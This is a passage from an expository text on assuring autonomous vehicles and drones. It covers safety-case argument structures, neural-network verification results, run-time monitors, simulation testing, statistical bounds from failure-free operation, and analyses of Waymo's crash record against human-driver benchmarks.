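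Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. This should reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The opposing team also has the easier job, since it needs only one strong defeater. As of 2020, they had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are.

### Assurance 2.0 and the limits of proof

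In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby regard a case as justified only when the people responsible have searched thoroughly for doubts, dealt with each one, and found no credible doubt left that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

To make doubts easier to find, Assurance 2.0 calls for each step of the argument to be deductive, which means that the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. In an inductive step, the subclaims only make it likely. Dividing people into those inside and outside the field is deductive because everyone is in one group or the other. Dividing a claim by hazard is usually inductive, because a drone whose developer has dealt with collisions, falls and battery fires may still have other hazards. The developer therefore has to state and support a separate claim that there are no others, which reviewers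 can then challenge directly.

Adelard, the London firm where Bloomfield works, offers templates for individual steps, known as CAE blocks. There are five:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as people inside and outside the field.
- **Calculation** derives a claim from other values, as with the distance the falling drone covers.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "light wind" with "no more than 5 metres a second".
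- **Substitution** replaces one claim with another that supports it, such as a claim about the finished drone with one about an identical prototype.
- **Evidence incorporation** links a test report or other evidence to the claim it directly supports.

Each block comes with conditions that the developer must meet. For example, a developer who uses test results from a prototype has to show that the finished drone matches the prototype in every respect that matters. Using the blocks can prevent some errors of reasoning, but the developer still has to supply the facts.

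Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that would be much less likely if the claim were false. A report that a system passed 1,000 tests is useful only if it shows that the passes were successive and that there were no other failures. An unreliable system would also pass 1,000 tests eventually if nobody counted its failures. Similarly, tests on an earlier version may provide no evidence about requirements that have since changed.

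Wagner and Carlan (2024) observe in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that most safety arguments are inductive in practice. In the drone case, for example, the division of people into two groups covers everyone, but no number of camera tests can guarantee that the camera will detect the next person. Nor can the developer prove that nobody will ever ride a motorbike into the field at 20 metres a second. Deductive steps move this uncertainty into the evidence and the assumptions, where reviewers can see it more easily, but they do not remove it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the starting points of an argument to be plausible rather than certain, and they allow inductive steps where these are strictly necessary and the developer marks the gap.

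Their stopping rule is harder to defend. They write that a case no longer meets their standard if there may be doubts nobody knows about. Taken literally, this would rule out every case for an autonomous system, because nobody can exclude an unknown doubt. The rule is workable only if "no credible doubt" means that competent people looked hard and found none, in which case its value depends on who looked and how hard.

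### Ready-made structures

Developers can build an argument using SACE, a method from the University of York that consists of an eight-stage process and a set of GSN patterns to fill in. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated the method in July 2026 in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, mainly by revising the verification stage.

SACE begins with the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then divides it into one claim about operation within the defined limits and another about operation outside them. The survey drone's case lacks the second claim. The drone turns back when the wind reaches 4 metres a second, but a sudden gust could exceed 5 before the drone lands, and the argument does not cover flying home in that wind. To follow SACE, the developer would have to show that the drone detects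 when it has left its limits and stays sufficiently safe until it returns to them or lands.

Hawkins and colleagues also give practical advice on describing those limits. An office robot developer should distinguish translucent walls from opaque ones, because some sensors cannot detect translucent walls. A shuttle bus developer should treat children and adults separately. But too much detail produces more combinations of conditions than anyone can analyse, and finding the right level may take several attempts.

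The method assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it does not cover legal and ethical questions or the work of keeping a system safe once it is in service. It applies only to individual systems, so a fleet of cooperating drones would need additional arguments.

The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, from the company Edge Case Research, gives more attention to the period after deployment. Wagner and Carlan divide its argument into three parts: the organisation has a sound safety culture, the engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously, and the operator deals properly with hazards that appear in use. They attach safety performance indicators to the claims. These are measurements that show when a claim may be false. For the survey drone, one indicator could be the number of people in the field whom the operator sees but the camera misses. If an indicator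 passes its threshold, the company may have to ground the fleet while it investigates.

This framework is meant for new vehicles that have too short a record to show statistically that their risk is low. Developers can rely at first on sound engineering and a good safety culture, then check their predictions against experience. That is reasonable, but a reviewer will find it harder to assess a company's culture than a braking test. Edge Case Research has published the first nine levels of the argument but not its templates for the supporting documents. The 2024 version did not cover cybersecurity. Wagner and Carlan say that companies still need a process for responding when an indicator shows that a claim is false.

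UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, developed it with Philip Koopman, who was then also at Edge Case Research. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case based on claims and provides long lists of matters to consider, written mainly for cars and light vans. Koopman summarised the standard by saying "We're not standardizing the product". It runs to 281 pages but is not a test and does not prescribe any technology, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains.

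The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed it as the latest edition in June 2026. The standard excludes risks that depend on how well a human driver supervises the vehicle or takes back control, and most details of information security. The survey drone's developer could use many of the prompts but would have to add others about flight. Even a car company cannot treat the lists as complete, because UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

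## Evidence before use: development records, proof, simulation and tests

Every branch of a dependability case ends in evidence. Before a system enters service, that evidence comes mainly from development records, mathematical proofs, simulations and tests of the real machine.

### Development records

Development records include design reviews, test results and the history of faults and repairs. The National Research Council committee expects every dependability case to use some of them, for example to show that the software in the field is the software that engineers analysed and tested. Records also show how a team responds to failure. The committee cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who argued that the real value of tests is to expose weaknesses in the methods and skills of the people who wrote the code. A team that traces a fault to a misunderstood requirement and corrects the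 requirement has probably prevented other faults.

Development records cannot establish a failure rate, and the committee found no scientific basis for the billion-hour figures that some certification schemes attach to their strictest procedures. Such figures rely on reasoning that works in manufacturing, where a factory that makes the same bolt thousands of times can measure a sample, assess its process and predict the quality of the rest. Software teams rarely make the same product twice, so they have no comparable sample. The committee accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but even the best process can produce seriously flawed software, and the committee considers the correlation too weak to be evidence of dependability.

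Rushby (2014) proposed a theory that would give development standards a measurable role. Following a standard gives a reviewer some confidence that the software has no faults, and this confidence supports a cautious prediction about failures. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults, the chance that it will run for any given period without failing is at least 95 per cent, because a program without faults never fails. The prediction is cautious because a faulty program might also run that long without failing. Rushby wanted to test the theory by experiment, and someone would still have to justify the 95 per cent. The theory suits conventional software better than a trained vision system, which will always misread some images and so can never be free of faults in this sense.

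If a system learns from data, its records have to cover the data too. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out that developers process training data through a long chain of software libraries, often written in Python, and that mistakes there can make the finished system less accurate. Good records can show that the developer trained the intended network on the intended data, but not how the network will behave on the road.

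### What a proof covers

A test checks one input, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input in a stated set. For the survey drone in the previous section, a proof could show that the safety unit always sends the stop signal when the measured speed exceeds 8 metres a second. The proof assumes that the measured speed is close to the real speed and that the processor runs the program as the mathematics describes. Tests of the whole machine can reveal that an assumption is false, which is one reason the National Research Council committee wants such tests even for formally verified software.

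Neural networks are harder to verify than the safety unit. A network is a long calculation whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. Many networks consist largely of units, called neurons, that add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative, so each neuron is either on or off. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) on-off patterns, and in the worst case a verifier may have to consider an enormous number of them.

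ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard early example. An experimental version uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and selects one of five turning advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked these networks against ten properties. One property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

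Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 problems from the ACAS Xu networks, each with a time limit of just under two minutes. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 47.

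The 139 proofs concern only the advice that a network gives for a certain range of measurements, so even they do not show that two aircraft will stay apart. That conclusion also depends on the measurements being accurate, the aircraft turning as advised, and the other aircraft not turning the same way. Some tools can analyse a network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls, but they need a mathematical model of the vehicle, and the model's accuracy becomes another domain assumption.

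### The networks that current tools can handle

Most leading tools save time by calculating a range that must contain the network's output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how this range can be too wide. Let *x* and *y* each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference then both lie between −2 and 2. A tool that adds these two results as if they were unrelated gets a total between −4 and 4. But the total is 2*x*, which lies between −2 and 2. If a developer correctly claimed that the total never exceeds 3, this method would still return "unknown".

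More careful methods track how the numbers depend on each other. If the range is still too wide, a tool can split the problem into smaller cases and repeat the calculation for each. This will eventually give a definite answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. The cruder methods are quicker and never prove a false claim, but they fail to prove some true ones.

The results of the highest-scoring tool in the 2026 competition show how far this approach goes:

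| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turning (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generates an image of a vehicle ahead and estimates its distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognises objects in small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

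A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs can vary. The photograph classifiers are much smaller, yet the tool ran out of time on a fifth of their problems, partly because the designers of that benchmark removed the easy ones. The competition also included a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change.

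The type of network also matters, because transformers, the design behind modern language models, contain more complicated operations. The two image-recognising transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their designers kept them shallow and narrow. Interest in the field is growing, however. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams, and the 2026 competition ranked thirteen tools.

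Memory is another limit, since standard tools have to fit the network and their own calculations onto a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the stored network between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on some wide networks without changing the results. The number of cases still grows exponentially with this method.

Proofs that cover every input remain far out of reach for full-sized language models. The basic reason, given in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10^47 sequences of just ten. Researchers can prove narrower results, such as those in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cover individual layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, for small changes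 around chosen inputs. These results describe a component's calculations, and an authority cannot learn from them what the model will write.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, the verifier could prove that the label was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels labelled only 57.2 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove the same for these larger changes on 35.5 per cent.

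### Whether the proven property matters for safety

Most proofs about image classifiers concern this kind of small change to a particular picture. Such a proof might show that slight noise will not make a classifier overlook the pedestrian in one photograph, but it does not cover the same pedestrian seen from another angle a second later. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore conclude that these results do not support a claim that the whole vehicle is robust.

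Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision systems cannot be verified at all against the properties that matter for road safety. A developer would want to prove that the system detects every pedestrian, but nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. They are more hopeful about planning software, whose inputs may already be positions and speeds. For example, a developer could try to prove that a planner never chooses a path through an object included in its input. The developer would still need other evidence that the input includes every object.

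The verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers, so a result close to the boundary may change when the network runs on different hardware. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, a developer who relies on one of these tools should justify that choice in the dependability case, as it would for test equipment.

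### Run-time monitors

A developer who cannot verify a complex controller may be able to limit what it can do. Sha (2001) described an influential version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks for danger and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler controller that engineers can verify. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, report that some researchers consider checks during operation unavoidable because proving a complex autonomous system correct in advance is intractable.

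The argument has to show that the monitor acts while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a truck is travelling at 20 metres a second, the switch takes half a second, and the brakes slow the truck by 5 metres a second every second. The truck covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 40 before it stops, so the monitor must act while the road ahead is clear for at least 50 metres. If the brakes are half as effective on a wet road, the truck needs 90 metres. A monitor always set for wet roads will be safer in the rain, but on dry roads it will often brake unnecessarily, which may cause a collision from behind.

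With this design, the developer no longer has to prove that the complex controller always makes good decisions. In the survey drone, for example, the safety unit can stop the motors whatever the survey computer does. But the monitor still needs data on where the obstacles are. If that data comes from the same camera and vision software that the main controller uses, both will miss any pedestrian the software fails to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend monitors but warn developers not to assume that two components fail independently. They want developers to estimate how often the components fail together, using experiments where possible.

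Some machines also lack a simple safe action. A small drone over an empty field can drop to the ground, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. For machines like these, the simple controller has a fairly complicated job, which makes it harder to verify. The monitor also needs a rule for recognising danger, which raises the same difficulties as writing a normative oracle.

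### Scenario coverage in simulation

Simulation lets developers repeatedly test situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage. They usually begin with a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They then vary the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed, the distance between them, the light and the width of the road. Twenty values for each of these five quantities give 3.2 million versions, which would take one computer about a year to run at ten seconds each. Developers therefore run a sample of the versions, or search for those in which the car comes closest to hitting the pedestrian.

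Scenario coverage measures how much of this range the developer has tried. A high figure supports the claim that the software copes with the listed scenarios within the chosen ranges, but it cannot account for scenarios nobody listed. The measure may also weight common and very rare situations equally, so an authority cannot convert it into an accident rate without knowing how often each occurs.

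Experience with ordinary software suggests some caution about coverage targets. Testers have long measured coverage by counting the statements or branches of a program that their tests reach. The National Research Council committee cites research showing that tests meeting a stricter coverage rule do not necessarily find more faults. It also cites a study of the demanding rule used for critical aircraft software, which found that tests could satisfy the rule and still miss a class of bugs that automated code analysis found easily. Scenario coverage may have the same weakness, since a million similar pedestrian crossings could reveal less than a few unusual ones.

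### Checking a simulator against the real world

Simulated results count as evidence about a real vehicle only if the simulator is accurate enough for the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to justify both the simulator's model of the vehicle and the software that runs it. Developers sometimes alter the driving software so it runs in the simulator, and they then have to explain why the results still apply to the unaltered version.

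The most direct check is to run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a self-driving car at a California test site and scenarios with a pedestrian crossing the road. They simulated many versions, then chose some that looked safe and some that looked unsafe to stage on the track. Of the cases unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of those safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track.

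A false alarm in the simulator wastes the developer's time, but a false "safe" could lead an authority to license a dangerous car for the road. In this experiment, about one in 15 of the apparently safe cases turned out to be unsafe. The experiment was small and used one car at one site, so the percentages do not apply to other simulators. Some of the researchers also worked for LG, which made the simulator. The method is still useful because an authority could ask any developer for the same comparison on scenarios the authority chooses.

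### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used simulation to test whether its software would have prevented real deaths. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

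In 52 of these, the software replaced the road user whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided the collision in 82 per cent of those and made it less severe in another 10 per cent. The outcome was about the same in the remaining 8 per cent, where another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because replacing a driver who ran a red light, for example, with software that stops at red lights removes the cause of the crash. The 39 responses are a harder test. In a 2022 study of 16 reconstructed crashes, Waymo's researchers compared the software with a model of a good human driver, one who is sober and always watching the danger. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions, so constant attention alone would apparently have prevented most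 of them. The software avoided 75 per cent, or two more crashes.

Both studies cover only crashes that people failed to avoid. They leave out the far more numerous occasions when a person avoided a crash and the software might not have, so they cannot show that the software is safer overall. The reconstructions also relied on police reports, which leave details uncertain. Waymo employees wrote both papers and tested their own company's software, and an outsider could not repeat the work without Waymo's help. The results support the narrower claim that the software would probably have avoided many of these crashes if the reconstructions and the simulator were accurate.

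### Driving tests for machines

Tests of the real vehicle avoid the simulator's errors, and some researchers would organise them like human licensing examinations. Cummings (2019) explored this idea in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems*. Learner drivers usually have their eyesight checked, answer questions about the rules and then drive with an examiner. Similar tests for a machine might check how reliably its sensors detect a child at dusk, whether it applies the right-of-way rules and how it drives in traffic. Tate and colleagues' comparison with the staged licences of new drivers is a similar proposal.

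The National Research Council committee observes that when many products face the same standard examination, experts become familiar with its tests and can judge how much a pass is worth. A developer's own tests are harder to assess, because the reviewer has to work out what they cover and what they miss. A standard examination can also expose a basic weakness with little effort, before anyone spends months reviewing the rest of the case.

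Passing a driving test is weaker evidence of a machine's competence than of a person's, because a person's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can judge a gap in traffic at one junction can usually do so at the next, and already knew what a fallen tree or a police officer was before learning to drive. A machine's abilities may not be linked in this way. It may handle a hard junction perfectly but fail to recognise an overturned lorry, because its training data included many junctions but no overturned lorries.

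The number and variety of the tests therefore matter much more for a machine. A car that fails to stop for a dummy pedestrian one time in ten would still stop in all of 20 trials about 12 per cent of the time. The developer may also have tuned the software to a known test, so the examiner should keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly.

If a thousand cars have the same hardware and software and do not learn separately, a test result for one is evidence about them all, whereas a person's driving test licenses only that person. This advantage makes it practical for the developer to run a much longer test than any human driver would take, and to repeat it after every update.

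## Operating records: how many hours or miles support a claim

Operation exposes a system to real weather, people and faults, including ones that testers did not think of. A long record without accidents is therefore good evidence of safety, but only for accident rates high enough to show up in a record of that length. Showing that a rate is very low takes a far longer record than most people would guess.

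### The zero-failure bound

If a drone's collisions are independent and occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it flies *n* hours without one is e^(−λn). A high rate would make a long clean record unlikely, so engineers can rule out every rate that gives such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λn ≈ 2.996, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

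If the developer claims fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours, it therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a collision. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day would fly these in a month. If one collision occurs, the calculation uses the chance of at most one, e^(−λn)(1 + λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is 4.74. The developer then needs about 47,400 hours in total.

The developer has to choose one of these tests in advance. Suppose it plans on 30,000 hours but continues to 47,400 if there is a collision. A drone that averages exactly one collision per 10,000 hours then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

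To have a good chance of passing the test, a developer needs a system much safer than its claim. A drone that only just meets the claim has a 5 per cent chance of flying 30,000 hours without a collision, and even one that is ten times safer has only a 74 per cent chance.

The bound also assumes that the software stays the same, that the operating record includes every collision, and that the drone flew in the conditions the claim covers. If it spent only 600 of its 30,000 hours in strong wind, those hours would bound the collision rate in strong wind at one per 200 hours.

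### What a mileage threshold shows

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires developers of driverless vehicles to complete at least 50,000 miles at each stage of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rule does not require these miles to be free of crashes or other events.

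Even if they were, 50,000 miles would bound the event rate at one per 16,700 miles, and 500,000 miles at one per 167,000. Human drivers do much better than one per 16,700. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, counted 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles on city streets, or one per 246,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash.

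The 50,000-mile threshold can still reveal a gross fault, since one that causes a crash every 5,000 miles on average will almost certainly appear within that distance. But the distance alone cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so most of the argument has to come from the safety case that California also requires.

### Rates too low to demonstrate

Aircraft regulators want catastrophic failures of critical systems to happen less than once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously. For this reason, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not measure the reliability of software in such systems.

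They also examined whether engineers could avoid some of this testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and having the system follow the majority. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest level and multiply the small failure probabilities. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often two versions fail together at such low rates would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

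Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how confident a failure-free record should make someone. Suppose a person has no initial opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without failure, the probability that person should assign to another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. To be 99 per cent confident about the next 1,000 hours, the person would need a record of 99,000 failure-free hours. Strigini (2021) applied the point to driverless cars in a talk and concluded that assessors have to use what they knew before the driving began.

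*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known calculation for cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving constantly at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. With one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles.

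The required distance also depends on the human rate chosen for comparison. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers on city streets were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes freeways. Using it would halve the required distance to about 136 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, but that record only gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

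### Starting from earlier confidence

These calculations ignore any evidence about the system from before it began operating. *Driving to Safety* uses classical statistics of this kind, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this approach with methods that also use earlier evidence. A developer with a proof of the safety unit and thousands of track tests has some reason for confidence before the system enters service.

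Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is, and revises it as evidence arrives. The result can depend heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a precise probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that a certain kind of failure will never occur. The method then uses the prior that gives the worst prediction among all those that fit this statement.

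Suppose a drone has flown 1,000 hours without a collision. Beforehand, an assessor was 90 per cent confident that its design rules out collisions within its operating limits, but had no view of the collision rate if it does not. The most pessimistic prediction for the next 1,000 hours comes from assigning the remaining 10 per cent to a rate of about one collision per 1,400 hours. A lower rate would make a future collision less likely, while a higher one would probably have caused a collision already. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of a person who began with no opinion.

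| Further hours planned | Chance of no collision, with 90% prior confidence (worst case) | Chance of no collision, with no prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 92.7% | 9.1% |

The example assumes a constant collision rate, unchanged software and the same conditions throughout. It also depends on the assessor's initial confidence of 90 per cent. An assessor who started at only 50 per cent would get 83 per cent for the next 1,000 hours. It is also unrealistic to claim that a drone relying on trained vision software will never collide, so the assessor would have to claim a very low collision rate instead, and the predictions would be somewhat worse.

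*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this kind of reasoning to justify introducing a new system gradually. The developer first operates the system so little that an accident is unlikely even under pessimistic assumptions. Each accident-free period then supports a somewhat longer or larger operation. The developer never has to demonstrate safety over the whole life of the fleet.

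The same reasoning may explain how authorities can certify airliners at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but perhaps only a thousand test flights before certification. However, the authority initially needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft of that type are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

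This is a good argument for limited licences that grow in stages, provided that each stage resembles the previous one and that someone would notice a failure. It cannot justify a large first step, and it does not remove the limits found in 1993. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that used conservative Bayesian inference to identify cases where road testing still could not demonstrate the desired reliability.

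### Waymo's crash record

According to Waymo's published record, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
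|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for mistakes in the comparison. With only three serious crashes, chance matters a good deal, but not nearly enough to explain the difference from 58.

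The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles. Waymo also does not compare deaths separately, because it considers even this mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough to support a claim about deaths only if there had been none, and only against the human death rate they used.

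Waymo's own researchers carried out the analysis, using crash reports that federal rules require the company to file and mileage figures from Waymo. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The method has passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but that paper covered 56.7 million miles, a much smaller record than the current one. According to Quartz (2026), critics want more independent evaluations.

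### Choosing the human benchmark

Driverless-car companies have had to report even light contacts, while human drivers often do not report crashes. US road safety officials estimate that police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the human figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

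Teoh and colleagues read the official descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They considered 78 per cent too minor to report. The rest included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

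This study is the best independent support for Waymo's claim, although it is a preprint and also relies on Waymo's mileage. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars. The results are less certain for particular crash types and cities. Waymo's cars hit cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but that comparison is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62 per cent fewer to 269 per cent more. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

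The two studies use very different benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area and includes only crashes reported to the police. Each study counts Waymo's crashes in a way that matches its own benchmark, and both find a large reduction. Comparing Waymo's count with the other study's human rate would give a reduction of only 47 per cent.

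Comparing rates in different units can cause a similar error. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers if someone compared it with the first figure. Waymo gives this example to explain why it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

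The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles used a harder one, recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than these cars, and 92 per cent fewer than the whole human-driven fleet. Waymo took part in this study as well, together with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

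Professional drivers would be another reasonable benchmark for a taxi service. Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim is wrong. Waymo's record includes so few serious crashes that any such comparison will be sensitive to how each side counts them. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

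Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. The researchers warn that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a service safe.

Some researchers don't use mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, so it can include every company that files federal reports. If driverless cars avoid junction crashes especially well, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total, which agrees with Waymo's data. But the mix doesn't show how often the cars crash, so a car with a favorable mix could still have a high crash rate.

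Dividing crashes by miles driven is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the benchmark, the location and the operating limits, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. Outsiders can do the calculation properly only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common yardstick. Waymo's results do not extend to its competitors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, driverless cars from Cruise, which has since closed its service, had a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

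### New software and new cities

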